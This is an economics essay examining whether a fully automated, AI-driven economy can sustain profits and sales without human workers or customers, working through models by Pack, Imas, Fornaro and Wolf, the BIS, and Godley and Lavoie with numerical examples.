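*Sraffa/von neumann and falling rate of profit* (Bhandari, 2002) relays an example by Spencer Pack that also includes goods people might want. In it, computers make more computers, gold and wheat, and wear out as they do. A unit of gold is defined to cost $1.

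| Computers used | Output | Cost | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 56 computers | $42 | $84 |
| 16 | 48 units of gold | $24 | $48 |
| 12 | 8 units of wheat | $18 | $36 |

The first row determines the profit rate, since 28 computers become 56. Every activity must therefore earn 100 percent, so a computer costs $1.50 and a unit of wheat costs $4.50. The 56 new computers only replace the old ones, so the economy doesn't grow. The owners receive $84 in profit, exactly enough to buy all the gold and wheat.

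A commenter on Milanović's essay makes the same point using the economist Michał Kalecki's result that profits equal investment plus capitalists' spending on their own consumption. The result leaves out government and foreign trade and assumes that workers spend all their wages, which is trivially true if there are no workers. Owners as a group can therefore make a profit without any wage earners as customers, provided they spend enough themselves.

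### Does the price hold up?

Kliman objects that Dmitriev's equation gives a profit rate only if machines have a price above zero. If they were free, the equation would reduce to 0 = 0 and the profit rate would be undefined. Kliman thinks free machines are likely, because an automated economy could produce ever more of them at no extra cost and without running short of natural resources.

But making machines has a cost here, because four machines wear out. In Pack's economy, a computer can produce three units of gold, so an owner who gave one away would give up $3 of gold. Computers would become free only if there were more gold and wheat than anyone could use. The objection is therefore strongest when the owners have all they want, which is a problem of demand rather than of missing labour.

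Kliman also objects that Dmitriev assumed machines keep the same price from one period to the next. In Kliman's reading of Marx, which heteconomist shares, five new machines contain only the value of the four old ones, since no worker has added to it. If each machine cost $1 at the start, the owner spent $4 and now has five machines worth 80 cents each, or $4 in total, so the profit is zero.

Yet the owner still has five machines instead of four. The two sides disagree about whether prices fall, but the return measured in machines is 25 percent either way. Falling prices would matter in practice, because someone who had kept $4 in cash could also buy five machines at the end of the period, and nobody would have a reason to run a factory rather than hold cash. If a central bank kept the price of a machine at $1, the factory owner would make $1 on $4 and do better than someone holding cash.

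A physical surplus is enough for a positive profit rate if people want the output and prices fall more slowly than productivity rises. Dmitriev's argument is a good reply to the claim that profit requires workers, but it does not show who, if anyone, benefits from the profit.

### Coal and iron for more coal and iron

Around the same time, the economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky went further and argued that capitalism needed hardly any workers and not much consumption. Bukharin (1925), in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, quotes a passage in which he imagines that machines have replaced every worker except one, who runs them all and makes new machines, along with consumer goods for the capitalists. If the capitalists prefer to save, the economy produces fewer consumer goods and more coal and iron, which are used to produce still more coal and iron until the minerals run out. Alexander's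 loop of steel and mining robots, described about a century later, is similar.

Tugan-Baranovsky worked from Marx's tables, which divide the economy into industries that make means of production and industries that make consumer goods. He argued that as long as the two grew in the right proportions, everything produced would find a buyer, even if total consumption fell. He blamed crises on wrong proportions, not on workers' poverty. According to *Tugan-Baranowsky and Effective Demand*, a modern study, his approach can be read in the spirit of John Maynard Keynes, with constantly rising investment demand that may always make up for missing consumer demand. Unlike Keynesian accounts, the study itself traces crises to a lack of surplus value rather than a lack of demand.

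In *The Accumulation of Capital*, Rosa Luxemburg objects that the tables are only arithmetic, which can be continued indefinitely on paper. In one of them, the wage bill falls by a quarter every year and the sums still work out. That shows the scenario is consistent, but not that real capitalists would behave that way. She also cites the socialist Karl Kautsky's explanation of why industry produces more and more machinery relative to consumer goods. A peasant household once grew flax and made its own linen, whereas hundreds of firms now help produce a single shirt, from cotton growers to makers of railway trucks. Most of these firms never deal with consumers, but they are still in business because consumers want shirts.

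Luxemburg's main complaint is that capitalists have no one to produce the surplus for if they neither consume it nor sell it to anyone else. Workers' consumption can't be the aim, since capitalists see it as a cost. She calls building machines only to build more machines a "merry-go-round in thin air".

Nikolai Bukharin, a Marxist who disagreed with both of them, was ruder. He said that if coal and iron served only to produce more coal and iron, the one remaining worker might as well spend the day spitting at the ceiling. If they also went into textile mills and breweries, he argued, the capitalists would face far more goods than they could ever consume. Unlike Luxemburg, Bukharin thought a purely capitalist economy could accumulate capital, but with recurring crises.

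Neither objection gives a physical reason why the machines would stop, and each firm can keep buying while it earns a good return, even if the economy as a whole has no purpose. Luxemburg herself described capitalists who behave this way as fanatics for expansion, which is strange but possible behavior. Bukharin's mountain of goods is a more practical worry, although owners who saw it coming could build fewer breweries and other consumer-goods plants. Luxemburg's question is best read as a question about who is better off. Tugan-Baranovsky's only answer is the capitalists, who consume very little in the extreme case.

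### Does growth mean meeting human needs?

In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle argues, without relying on Marx, that economic value comes from meeting people's needs. This makes it "a moral metric, not a technical one". Coyle complains that most studies of AI and growth cover how much more AI will produce, but few cover what the extra output is for. In Coyle's account, growth depends on finding new problems that people want solved, and a technology stops driving growth once it has solved its problem.

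In one of Coyle's examples, people in the mid-19th century had to work three hours to buy an hour of comfortable reading light. By the late 20th century, they had to work less than half a second. Electricity changed almost everything people do, but generating it now accounts for only about 2 percent of UK GDP. Printing accounts for 0.5 percent. Coyle expects that as AGI gets cheaper, its share of GDP will shrink in the same way, and people will spend relatively more on human relationships and handmade things.

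This prediction depends on something other than AGI remaining scarce. When light became cheap, people spent the savings on goods and services that power companies did not supply. AGI, by definition, could do nearly all the work of supplying those too. Its share of the economy might still fall if people insisted on buying from other people, but the histories of electricity and printing cannot show whether they would.

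Coyle's definition of value also differs from what GDP measures. GDP includes investment, so it could grow quickly in a closed machine economy with no human customers. Coyle could fairly judge that growth worthless to people, but that wouldn't make it impossible.

In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) defines value as a lasting contribution to people's ability to flourish, and treats price, profit and GDP as only partial signals of it. These signals could become much less reliable after AGI. Something that benefits everyone might cost almost nothing, and a monopolist could charge a high price for something harmful. Even customer satisfaction would be weaker evidence of a benefit if AI systems had helped create the wants they then satisfied.

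Output, profit and welfare can separate in several ways, even while the machines run perfectly well:

| Machine economy | Do owners record a profit? | Who is better off? |
|---|---|---|
| A public body runs the robots and gives the goods away | No | Everyone who receives them |
| Owners spend their profit on gold and wheat, as in Pack's example | Yes | The owners |
| Owners reinvest everything and never spend any of it | Yes | Perhaps nobody |

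The first case would not be capitalism in heteconomist's sense, though the people in it might welcome that. In the last case, Tugan-Baranovsky's coal and iron example, the owners get richer on paper and may enjoy the power that brings, but nobody has more to eat or wear than before.

In all three cases, only people can be better off. Ruan starts from the same position and does not assume that current AI systems are conscious or have welfare, but says that credible evidence of either would mean revising whose flourishing counts. An economy with no people in it could then still be good for the machines trading in it.

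## When would output go unsold if people lost their wages?

The owners in Pack's economy of computers, gold and wheat sell everything they produce because they spend their whole $84 profit on it. If they wanted only half of the gold and wheat, the other half would go unsold, and they would soon stop producing it. Several economists have tried to work out whether something similar could happen to a whole economy as AI replaces workers.

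The worry is that replacing staff with AI would reduce total spending. A firm that does this pays less in wages and makes more profit. The owners who receive the profit are mostly richer than the workers who lost the wages, and they spend a smaller part of any extra income. Shops and factories would therefore sell less. Firms with idle machines would stop ordering new ones, so machine makers would lose customers too and cut their own staff and orders.

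The marginal propensity to consume is the share of an extra dollar that someone spends on consumption. If workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents, each dollar that moves from wages to profit cuts consumer spending by 70 cents. Total sales hold up only if someone spends those 70 cents on something else, such as a new machine.

### An island with 10 customers

To explain the problem, Imas describes an island with 100 workers and 10 owners. The workers catch fish and pick coconuts with the owners' nets and ladders, and spend all their wages on fish and coconuts. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more.

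Then someone invents nets that fish by themselves. The fishers move to the coconut groves, fish gets cheaper, and the workers may be better off than before. But when a machine takes over coconut picking too, no work is left for them, so they earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 fish and coconuts a day, but the owners want only 200, so the island produces 200.

Suppose each worker used to eat five fish and five coconuts a day. Output was 1,200 a day before automation cut it by five-sixths. The owners are now each other's only customers, so their income falls until it equals what they spend, leaving them with no unspent money.

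To keep output at 1,200, the owners would have to find a use for another 1,000 fish and coconuts a day. They could pay people to sing to them or build them a palace, or feed a crew that builds boats to explore other islands. They could also give or lend the workers money for dinner. In the story they do none of this, and they don't build more machines, because they see nobody who would buy the output.

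A reader of Imas's essay pointed out that someone has to make the harvesting machine, and that person would still earn a wage. So the collapse requires machines that make the machines too. It also requires the owners to keep the workers out of the groves and off the beach, because otherwise the workers could feed themselves by picking coconuts by hand and trading them with each other for fish.

Imas also puts the argument into numbers. At the start GDP is 100, the labour share is 60 percent, and workers and owners spend 90 and 20 cents of each extra dollar. On top of that, people buy 38 units of goods whatever their income, which Imas calls baseline consumption. With no investment and no government, GDP equals consumption:

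GDP = baseline consumption / (1 − marginal propensity to consume)

The marginal propensity to consume for the whole economy is the average of the two groups' propensities, weighted by their shares of income: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. With baseline consumption of 38, GDP is 38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100. Suppose AI then cuts the labour share to 5 percent, which lowers the marginal propensity to 0.235. Prices fall by 30 percent, but people already have most of what they want, so baseline consumption rises only to 40. GDP falls by nearly half, to 40 / 0.765, or about 52, although the economy could produce far more than before.

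The result depends heavily on how much owners spend:

| Owners spend, out of each extra dollar | GDP after automation |
|---|---|
| 20 cents | 52 |
| 40 cents | 70 |
| 60 cents | 104 |

GDP stays at 100 if owners spend about 58 cents. It also stays at 100 if lower prices lead people to roughly double their baseline consumption, so the fall in GDP depends as much on people not wanting to consume more as on the lost wages.

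### Where do the savings go?

That calculation treats money that owners save as leaving the economy. Normally a bank or an investor lends it to a firm that wants to buy machines. If people save more, interest rates fall, and firms borrow and invest more. Imas therefore adds investment, starting at 15 percent of output. To keep GDP at 100 after the labour share collapses, investment would have to rise above 50 percent of output. If interest rates can't fall far enough for that, GDP settles at about 37, and the stock of machines shrinks by a similar proportion.

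Imas considers investment of more than 50 percent unrealistic unless firms find many more profitable projects than they have today. But the steel company and the robot maker reinvest everything, at a profit of 22.5 percent a period. If robots could build robots that cheaply, firms would have plenty of profitable projects. The figure of 37 is for an economy where production is almost fully automated but firms have only today's opportunities to invest, and it is hard to see why both would stay true for long.

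Imas doubts that AI will shrink the economy. The labour share would probably fall less and more slowly than in the example, rich owners might find new things to buy, such as life extension or AI companions, and governments would probably step in before GDP started falling. But Imas still expects weak demand to hold back AI-driven growth.

### Why firms would cut their own customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why firms might keep laying people off even if their managers foresaw the drop in sales. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving in wages, but its competitors bear most of the lost sales.

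In their model, several identical firms sell to the same customers, and each decides once how many of its jobs to give to AI. Wages are fixed. The sales that all the firms together lose for each automated job are:

ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w

Here w is the wage, λ is the fraction of income that workers spend on these firms' products, and η is the fraction of the lost wage that displaced workers recover from new jobs or benefits. Suppose the wage is $100, workers spend half their income on the firms' products, and displaced workers recover 30 percent of their wages. Then each automated job costs the firms $35 in sales. If AI does the job for $30, the firm that automates it saves $70. With ten firms, its share of the lost sales is only $3.50.

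Some jobs are harder to automate than others. Suppose the cost of automating a job rises steadily from nothing for the easiest to $100 for the hardest. Each of the ten firms then automates until the next job would cost $66.50, which is about two-thirds of its jobs. If the firms could act as one, they would count the full $35 of lost sales and stop at 35 percent. Their combined profit would then rise by about $6 for every job they started with, compared with about $1 when they act separately. With a very large number of firms, the owners still lay off most of their staff, but their combined profit doesn't rise.

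A monopolist would stop automating at 35 percent, because it would bear all the lost sales itself. More competition therefore makes the problem worse. More productive AI usually does too, because each firm also automates to take customers from the others, and they can't all succeed. Lower wages make automation less attractive, but they don't remove the gap between the sales a firm loses by automating and the sales all firms lose as a result.

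Owners can even end up worse off than if nobody had automated. Suppose AI costs $80 and is easy to install. Each firm saves $20 for each job it automates and loses only $3.50 of its own sales, so it automates everything. But each automated job reduces the firms' combined sales by $35, so every firm ends up $15 a job poorer. A promise to hold back would not last, because each firm does better by automating, no matter what the others do.

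However, this trap arises only if AI is fairly expensive or hard to install. If AI costs $30 a job and nothing to install, replacing everyone raises the firms' combined profit by $35 a job, so the firms would choose full automation even if they acted as one. The workers still lose their wages, but the owners have no reason to regret it. The warning to owners is therefore weakest when AI is extremely cheap and capable, even though that is also when the fewest workers would be left.

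The model also accounts for only part of where the money goes. In the basic version, owners buy nothing from the firms, and the money firms pay for AI goes to nobody in the model. In an extension, owners spend some of their profit on the firms' products. If AI saves $70 a job, sales don't fall as long as owners spend half of that. If it saves $20, even spending all of it doesn't make up for the lost $35.

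But in that case the other $80 of the old wage goes to an AI supplier, which may spend it on chips, electricity and data centres. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect the harm to be greater in an economy with many sectors, since people laid off in one sector buy less from all the others. That is true, but AI suppliers and their owners also buy from other sectors, and total sales depend on how much all these buyers spend.

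Their preferred remedy is a tax on each automated job equal to the sales other firms lose because of it, which is $31.50 when there are ten firms. They find that a universal basic income would not slow automation, because the payment is the same however many jobs a firm automates. It would still raise sales, which would help with the problem of unsold goods. They also say that layoffs are not yet large and fast enough for the effect to be easy to detect.

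### A slump or a boom

Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model spending across the whole economy in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, a working paper from Pompeu Fabra University. In their model, workers spend all their wages. Capitalists, who make up a tenth of the population and own all the machines, save partly because they enjoy being wealthy. Wages are slow to change, so people can lose their jobs when sales fall. AI increases the share of work that machines do, which increases the share of income that goes to capitalists.

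Since workers spend every dollar they earn, wages always come back to firms as sales. Capitalists and investing firms have to buy the rest:

capital share × output = capitalists' consumption + investment

Suppose output is 100 and the capital share is 40 percent, so capitalists and investing firms buy 40. AI then raises the capital share to 43 percent, the increase in Fornaro and Wolf's numerical example. If those purchases stay at 40, output falls to 40 / 0.43, or about 93. Workers now get 57 percent of 93 instead of 60 percent of 100, so their income falls from 60 to 53. Capitalists still earn 40. Output falls even though AI lets the economy produce slightly more with its existing machines.

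In the model, firms' purchases of machines stay at 40 if the central bank holds the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) constant. Firms want more machines for each dollar of sales, but they expect fewer sales, and the two effects cancel out. Each firm still has good reason to automate, but if they all do, they may sell less in total, which Fornaro and Wolf call a paradox of productivity.

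The same arithmetic can be extended to full automation, though this goes far beyond the original example. With a capital share of 100 percent, nobody would be employed and output would be 60 percent lower, at 40, but capitalists and investing firms would buy all of it.

If the central bank instead sets interest rates to keep everyone employed, firms invest heavily, and output rises over the years until it is 10 percent higher. Workers consume less at first because their share of income drops immediately, while the new machines take time to build. Eventually workers consume more than before, because output has grown enough to outweigh their smaller share.

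Two problems could make it harder for the central bank to maintain full employment. First, firms need fewer workers for a given amount of output, so they will keep everyone on only if wages fall relative to prices. Wages fall slowly, so prices have to rise, and the central bank must accept some inflation. Second, after the investment boom ends, the interest rate needed for full employment drops below its old level, and if it drops below zero, the central bank may be unable to cut rates that far. In a version of the model where safe bonds pay only about 0.5 percent before AI arrives, the central bank cannot cut rates far enough, and output stays below what the economy could produce. A wage subsidy would help with both problems, because it makes workers cheaper to employ and gives them more to spend.

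Fornaro and Wolf stress that they are not predicting a slump and call their numbers highly speculative. They also leave out the chance that AI speeds up growth in general. If firms and owners expected much faster growth, they might spend more right away, and demand could rise by itself.

### When saving does turn into investment

In both Imas's example and Fornaro and Wolf's slump, too little of what owners save becomes investment. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes a problem that could arise even if investment grows. As automation spreads, investment takes up a larger share of total output, leaving a smaller share for consumption, so companies earn less from inventing things to sell to consumers.

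The fullest account of the model is in the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026). AI can take over a rising share of tasks, and the population consists of workers and capital owners, who spend different parts of their income. Companies look ahead and pay for the next innovation only if they expect its profits to cover the cost. By changing how far automation can go and how much innovation relies on consumers, Rungcharoenkitkul gets four scenarios:

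| Scenario | Growth | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at 2 percent a year | Falls less than in the demand bottleneck, if at all |
| Limited productivity boost | Rises by a fixed amount | Falls less than in the demand bottleneck, if at all |
| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating | Falls towards zero |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then drops below its old trend | Falls, but not as far as with transformative AI |

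In the demand bottleneck, growth speeds up at first. Then companies see that the future market for their products is shrinking and stop paying to automate the next task. People keep some of their jobs because automation has stalled. This is much milder than the collapse on the island, but it lasts, and a central bank could not end it just by getting savings invested.

The transformative scenario resembles the standard result, in which demand is not a problem. Trammell and Korinek, for example, find that full automation of production would raise growth dramatically and lower labour's share of income. The BIS objects that such models assume consumer demand keeps up with what the economy can produce.

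But an invention can be profitable without serving consumers. Suppose someone designs a mining robot that digs up 7 tonnes of steel instead of 6 and costs no more to build. The two companies in the steel loop could then grow by about 32 percent a period instead of 22.5 percent. They would pay a good price for the design, even though neither has ever sold anything to a household. They would have no reason to pay for a better kitchen design. The bottleneck therefore depends on how much of the reward for innovation comes from households, which the BIS lists among today's unknowns. It also depends on how quickly competition cuts profits in the AI sector and how fast AI products and equipment become obsolete.

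### Does production create its own buyers?

The traditional reply to such fears is Say's law, named after the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say and usually summarized as "supply creates its own demand". When a firm sells something for $100, all of it becomes someone's income, as wages, profit, or payments to suppliers who pay wages and profit in turn. People as a group can therefore always afford what they have produced. Automation changes who gets the income but does not eliminate it.

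Kotlikoff's *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* explains the law with the example of Joe, who makes shoes, and Sally, who makes pizza. If they swap, each has supplied something and received something of the same value. If they don't, each keeps their own product and can be said to have "demanded" it. Supply equals demand either way, so Kotlikoff calls the law a tautology. National accountants similarly count an unsold robot as investment by its maker.

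Kotlikoff sees some economic sense in the idea. Making something that others value gives them a reason to make something in return. But Joe has to believe that Sally will want the shoes he makes, and Sally has to believe that Joe will want her pizza. If neither is sure, both may give up their work and live on wild berries.

Say's law holds even on Imas's island. The owners produce 200 fish and coconuts and eat them all, so nothing goes unsold, but the workers go hungry. The law rules out a permanent surplus of unsold goods, because firms stop making what they can't sell. It doesn't guarantee that firms will use all their machines or that everyone will have an income.

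Kotlikoff has a different fear, based on *Robots Are Us*, a paper he wrote with Seth Benzell, Guillermo Lagarda and Jeffrey Sachs. In their model, people work when young, live on their savings when old, and leave nothing to their children. Better technology makes software last longer. At first this is good for programmers, and the economy booms. But old software keeps working after the programmers who wrote it retire, so firms need fewer new programmers, and wages fall. Young people then save less, and the next generation has less machinery to work with.

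In one simulation that Imas reports, national income rises by 7.8 percent, then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting level, while the stock of machinery shrinks by 65 percent. If people save a much larger share of their wages, they end up permanently better off instead.

Kotlikoff describes this as demand limiting supply, because the young cannot afford to buy enough capital. But the problem is nearly the opposite of the one on the island. The island's owners have more machines than they can use, and more spending would put those machines to work. The economy in *Robots Are Us* has too few machines, and a government that tried to help by raising consumption would leave it with even fewer.

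### What would have to go wrong

Say's law is most convincing when people barter. With money, Joe can sell his shoes and keep the cash, leaving Sally with a pizza she can't sell. Defenders of the law would answer that Sally can lower her price until someone buys. If all prices and wages fell quickly, the same amount of money would buy more, and sales could recover. The slump that Fornaro and Wolf describe does depend on wages adjusting slowly. But lower prices are little help to a person with no income, or to an owner who doesn't want more fish.

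Saving is also different from hoarding. An owner who buys newly issued shares in a robot company has consumed nothing, but the company can spend the money on steel. The money stops moving only if somebody decides to hold it, perhaps because no project looks worth the risk. So whether saving turns into hoarding depends largely on how many useful things there are to build. Wealthy owners can fill a gap in demand by investing, without consuming more, as long as they expect new power stations and factories to be profitable. If they stop expecting that, the government may have to fill the gap by running a deficit.

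Purchases by AI agents make up for consumers' lost spending only if they are investments or lead to one. An AI firm that buys a robot to build more robots replaces a consumer's purchase dollar for dollar. If it buys electricity to write software for a supermarket, the sales of electricity and software will last only if the supermarket has shoppers.

### A permanent need or a difficult transition?

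In these models somebody has to spend, but it could be owners who keep buying robots, so none of the models shows that an economy must always have human customers. The slump in Fornaro and Wolf's model ends if the central bank or the government can raise spending enough. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas study a single round of layoffs and expect workers to recover more of their lost income over time. Rungcharoenkitkul's bottleneck can last only if inventors keep depending on households for their profits. The island's output would stay low for as long as its owners wanted nothing else.

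The models give more reason to worry about the transition. Today's economy mostly serves households, and a restaurant chain that loses its customers cannot turn its kitchens into a steel mill. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that rearranging the US economy for rapid growth would take several years even with full automation. Consumer spending could fall well before the orders for mines and robot factories arrive. Companies that saw sales falling across the economy might then delay those orders, even though they would have made money if they had all gone ahead at once.

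The shortage of buyers could also return much later, once the mine in the steel loop is full and the companies have steel to spare. A nearby town might badly need the steel for houses, but if its people had no wages, shares or benefits, the companies would earn nothing by delivering it.

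## What do government spending and taxation do to the circulation of money?

A government could give the people of that town money to buy the steel. Whether this would work depends on where the money comes from, what the steel company does with it, and why the company would want it. A stock-flow consistent model can help answer these questions because it follows every payment, unlike von Neumann's model, which has no money in it.

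In a stock-flow consistent model, every payment comes from one party, goes to another and changes their balances. Nikiforos and Zezza (2017), in *Stock-flow Consistent Macroeconomic Models*, explain that the accounting has no "black holes" where money can disappear. One party's debt is also another's asset.

### AI firms in place of households

Wynne Godley and Marc Lavoie's textbook *Monetary Economics* introduces the method with a model called SIM. *Model SIM*, from the documentation for the modelling software MacroStat, lists the model's eleven equations. Households work, pay part of their wages in tax, spend part of the rest and keep what remains as cash. The government buys goods with money it creates. The model has no banks, machines or interest.

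Suppose AI firms replace the households, sell to each other and to the government, and employ no one. This example is only an illustration, because Godley and Lavoie did not design SIM for this case. But in *Fiscal Policy in a Stock-Flow Consistent (SFC) Model* (2007), they apply a similar spending rule to the whole private sector, without separating households from firms.

The illustration needs four equations:

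Y = C + G

T = 0.2 × Y

C = 0.6 × (Y − T) + 0.4 × H₋₁

change in H = G − T

Y is the firms' total sales. C is what they buy from each other, G is what the government buys, and T is tax, at 20 percent of sales. H is the money the firms hold, and H₋₁ is what they held at the end of the previous period. In the third equation, firms spend 60 percent of their after-tax sales plus 40 percent of the money they already held.

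Y is not GDP, because C can include intermediate purchases such as electricity. Prices never change, and firms can produce whatever anyone orders.

The last equation describes where money comes from. In *The Simplest Model with Government Money* (Godley and Lavoie, 2007), government money appears when the government pays for something and disappears when someone pays tax. The firms' money therefore grows by what the government spends minus what it collects in tax.

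### Sales with and without a government

Suppose nobody has any money at the start, and the government then buys 20 worth of goods every period.

| Period | Government buys (G) | Firms buy (C) | Sales (Y) | Tax (T) | Money held at the end (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18.5 | 38.5 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 20 | 27.9 | 47.9 | 9.6 | 22.7 |
| 3 | 20 | 35.9 | 55.9 | 11.2 | 31.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 66.3 | 86.3 | 17.3 | 64.9 |
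| Eventually | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20 | 80 |

The firms that sell to the government spend some of the money at other firms, which spend some of it in turn. As long as tax brings in less than 20, the government puts in more money than it takes out, and sales rise. With a tax rate of 20 percent, tax reaches 20 when sales reach 100, and sales then stop rising. In general, sales settle at G divided by the tax rate.

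By then the firms hold 80 in money. The government has issued 80 that it has not yet taxed back, so its debt, in this simple sense, is also 80.

If the government is removed and the firms keep their 80, they pay no tax, and sales come to 80 a period, because 60 percent of 80 plus 40 percent of 80 is 80. The firms as a group receive exactly what they spend, so they have the same amount of money in the next period. Sales therefore stay at 80 indefinitely, even though there are no human customers.

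The firms buy 80 from each other with or without the government. When there is a government, they also sell it 20 and pay 20 in tax, which leaves them with the same receipts and balances.

However, firms can have steady sales without producing anything for final use. If all 80 were intermediate purchases, this economy's GDP would be zero.

A government that taxes without spending is much worse for sales than no government. If it stops buying but still collects 20 percent, sales drop immediately from 100 to 61.5. Each period's tax then removes some of the remaining money, so sales fall to 52, then 44, and are below 14 by the tenth period. Eventually the firms have no money left to pay each other and sales stop, even though the technology hasn't changed.

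### Hoarding

Suppose instead that firms become more cautious and spend only 20 percent of their balances each period. Godley and Lavoie's formula for how much money people want to hold, relative to their after-tax income, is:

(1 − share of income spent) / share of balances spent

With the original habits, this ratio is 0.4 / 0.4 = 1, so firms want to hold one period's after-tax receipts. The new habits raise it to 0.4 / 0.2 = 2, so firms want to hold two periods' worth.

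Without a government, only 80 in money exists. One firm can build up its balance by buying less, but other firms then receive less and their balances shrink. When all firms try this, their average balance stays the same because the total is still 80. Sales fall by half, to 40 per period, at which point 80 is enough for two periods.

A government that keeps spending 20 can eventually get sales back to 100. Sales first fall to 69, which lowers tax revenue to 13.8. The government then spends 6.2 more than it collects, and the firms add that amount to their balances. As deficits continue to raise their balances, the firms spend a little more each period. Sales return to 100 once the balances have grown from 80 to 160, but recovering half of the lost sales takes about nine periods. To prevent any fall in sales, the government would have to spend 36 in the first period and 32.8 in the second, and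 then gradually go back to 20.

| Government | Share of balances that firms spend | Sales settle at | Money held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends 20, taxes at 20 percent | 40 percent | 100 | 80 |
| None | 40 percent | 80 | 80 |
| Taxes at 20 percent, spends nothing | 40 percent | 0 | 0 |
| None | 20 percent | 40 | 80 |
| Spends 20, taxes at 20 percent | 20 percent | 100 | 160 |

This economy needs spenders, who don't have to be human. It needs the government only to replace the money that taxes remove or to supply money that firms want to hoard.

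The recovery depends on firms eventually having enough money. An AI firm whose goal was the largest possible bank balance would never reach that point. If all firms still spent 60 percent of their receipts but never spent their savings, sales would fall to zero without a government. A government that spent 20 could keep sales at 38.5, but it would run a permanent deficit of 12.3 per period.

Growth is another reason for deficits, because larger sales require more money. Godley and Lavoie find that the government should balance its budget, after allowing for inflation, only when the economy isn't growing. In their main example, the economy grows by 2.5 percent a year with 2 percent inflation, and the government needs a deficit of 1.8 percent of GDP to keep everyone employed.

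The steel loop grows by 22.5 percent a period. If its companies had the original spending habits and paid the 20 percent tax, the government would need a deficit of about 11.5 percent of sales for prices to stay constant. Banks could supply the extra money instead, or prices could fall by about 18 percent a period.

Permanent deficits could make government debt grow out of control. Godley and Lavoie test this by raising the interest rate on the debt to 10 percent, far above the growth rate. The ratio of debt to GDP rises from 41 to 93.5 percent and then stops rising. Bondholders spend part of their wealth and pay tax on their interest, so the government can buy less and still keep everyone employed. It could not cut its purchases this way if the savings belonged to AI firms that never spent them.

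### Paying the money to people

The equations are the same whatever the government does with its 20. It could buy computing for its own use, or it could pay the 20 to people, who would then spend it at the AI firms. Sales would still settle at 100 if it paid people, and they would buy a fifth of the output without working or owning anything. They would be back in the circular flow as buyers, but only because the government paid them as citizens.

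The firms pay 20 in tax, the government gives it to people, and people spend it on groceries and housing from the firms. The firms end up with as much money as they started with, but they have handed over 20 worth of goods.

Once the government's budget balances, people's share of sales equals the tax rate. If the government taxed sales at 40 percent and paid people 40, sales would again be 100, but people would buy 40 and the firms would buy 60 from each other. If it paid people 40 and left the tax at 20 percent, sales would rise to 200. People would still buy a fifth of what was sold, but the total would be twice as large, assuming the firms could produce that much.

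People's share of GDP would probably be larger than their share of sales, because GDP excludes intermediate purchases. If the 80 that firms spent on each other's products were all investment, GDP would be 100 and people would buy a fifth of it. If half of the 80 were intermediate purchases, GDP would be 60 and people would buy a third. If all of it were, GDP would be 20 and people would be the only final customers.

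heteconomist suggests two ways for a government to keep up demand in a fully mechanised economy: hire people to do work outside the market, or pay them a basic income. Public jobs would make people workers again, though not because the AI firms needed them.

*Teknologisk arbejdsløshed* (Christensen, 2016), a Danish master's thesis, adds unemployment caused by technology to a larger model by Godley and Lavoie, then tests a basic income. The payments keep up demand and employment, and government debt does not spiral. Christensen concludes that the obstacles to a basic income are more political than economic. But businesses in the model still need workers, so it describes a partly automated economy rather than a closed machine economy.

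### Prices, capacity and habits

In an experiment in MacroStat's documentation, the government raises its spending from 20 to 25 and national income rises from 100 to 125. A government in SIM could keep doubling output by raising its spending, because the model assumes that firms can produce whatever customers order.

Suppose the AI firms can produce at most 80 worth of goods at the old prices. The government still pays people 20, and total spending still settles at 100. But now 100 buys only what 80 used to buy, so prices end up 25 percent higher. People get 16 worth of goods at the old prices, and the firms get 64. People's share is the same as before, but this time the firms can buy less from each other than when there was no government.

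The share of output that firms can give up without shrinking depends on the technology, which SIM leaves out. The steel loop would stop growing if people took 18.4 percent of its output, and would shrink by 2 percent a period if they took a fifth. The payments to people would still balance in money, even though the mine would slowly run out of robots.

Fixed prices also make hoarding look more damaging than it might be, since the cautious firms could have made up for the lost sales by halving their prices. But while prices are falling, a firm has good reason to delay buying.

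Fixed spending habits may be the least realistic assumption. Firms in the illustration always spend 60 percent of their receipts each period, and that figure is made up. A real firm orders a machine because it expects the machine to be profitable, which depends largely on whether other firms will be buying.

### Where would profit come from?

Jerome Levy, a wholesaler of knitted goods in the US, ran into a related puzzle in 1908. He would spend $1,000 on rent, merchandise and wages and expect to get $1,100 back. *Profits* (Levy, 2000) recounts that he could see how his $1,000 had gone into circulation, but not where the other $100 came from.

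Levy's answer was the same profit equation that Kalecki found about 30 years later. Leaving out government and foreign trade, everything that firms sell goes to workers, to owners or to investment. All the income is either wages or profit. So:

wages + profits = workers' consumption + owners' consumption + investment

If workers spend all their wages, wages and workers' consumption cancel out:

profits = owners' consumption + investment

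Businesses can profit from their own spending on investment. Notes on the Crises' *Where do profits come from?* explains that when a company buys a $100 machine, the seller receives $100 in revenue, but the buyer has not made a $100 loss because it now owns the machine. Electricity is a cost to the buyer, which offsets the seller's revenue, so trade in electricity and data could keep money moving between AI firms forever without adding to their combined profit.

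heteconomist's *Some Intuition on the Profit Equation, Courtesy of Kalecki* gives an example, in billions of dollars:

| Firms that make | Wages | Profit | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines and other investment goods | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Consumer goods for owners | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Consumer goods for workers | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 17 |

Total profit is 7, the same as the combined sales of investment goods and owners' consumer goods. Now suppose robots replace all the workers while owners keep spending as before. The firms that made goods for workers have no customers left, so they close. The other firms no longer pay wages, so their whole revenue of 7 is profit. Output falls from 17 to 7, but owners as a group earn as much as before. Supermarket owners lose all their profit, and the owners of machine makers and yacht builders gain the same amount.

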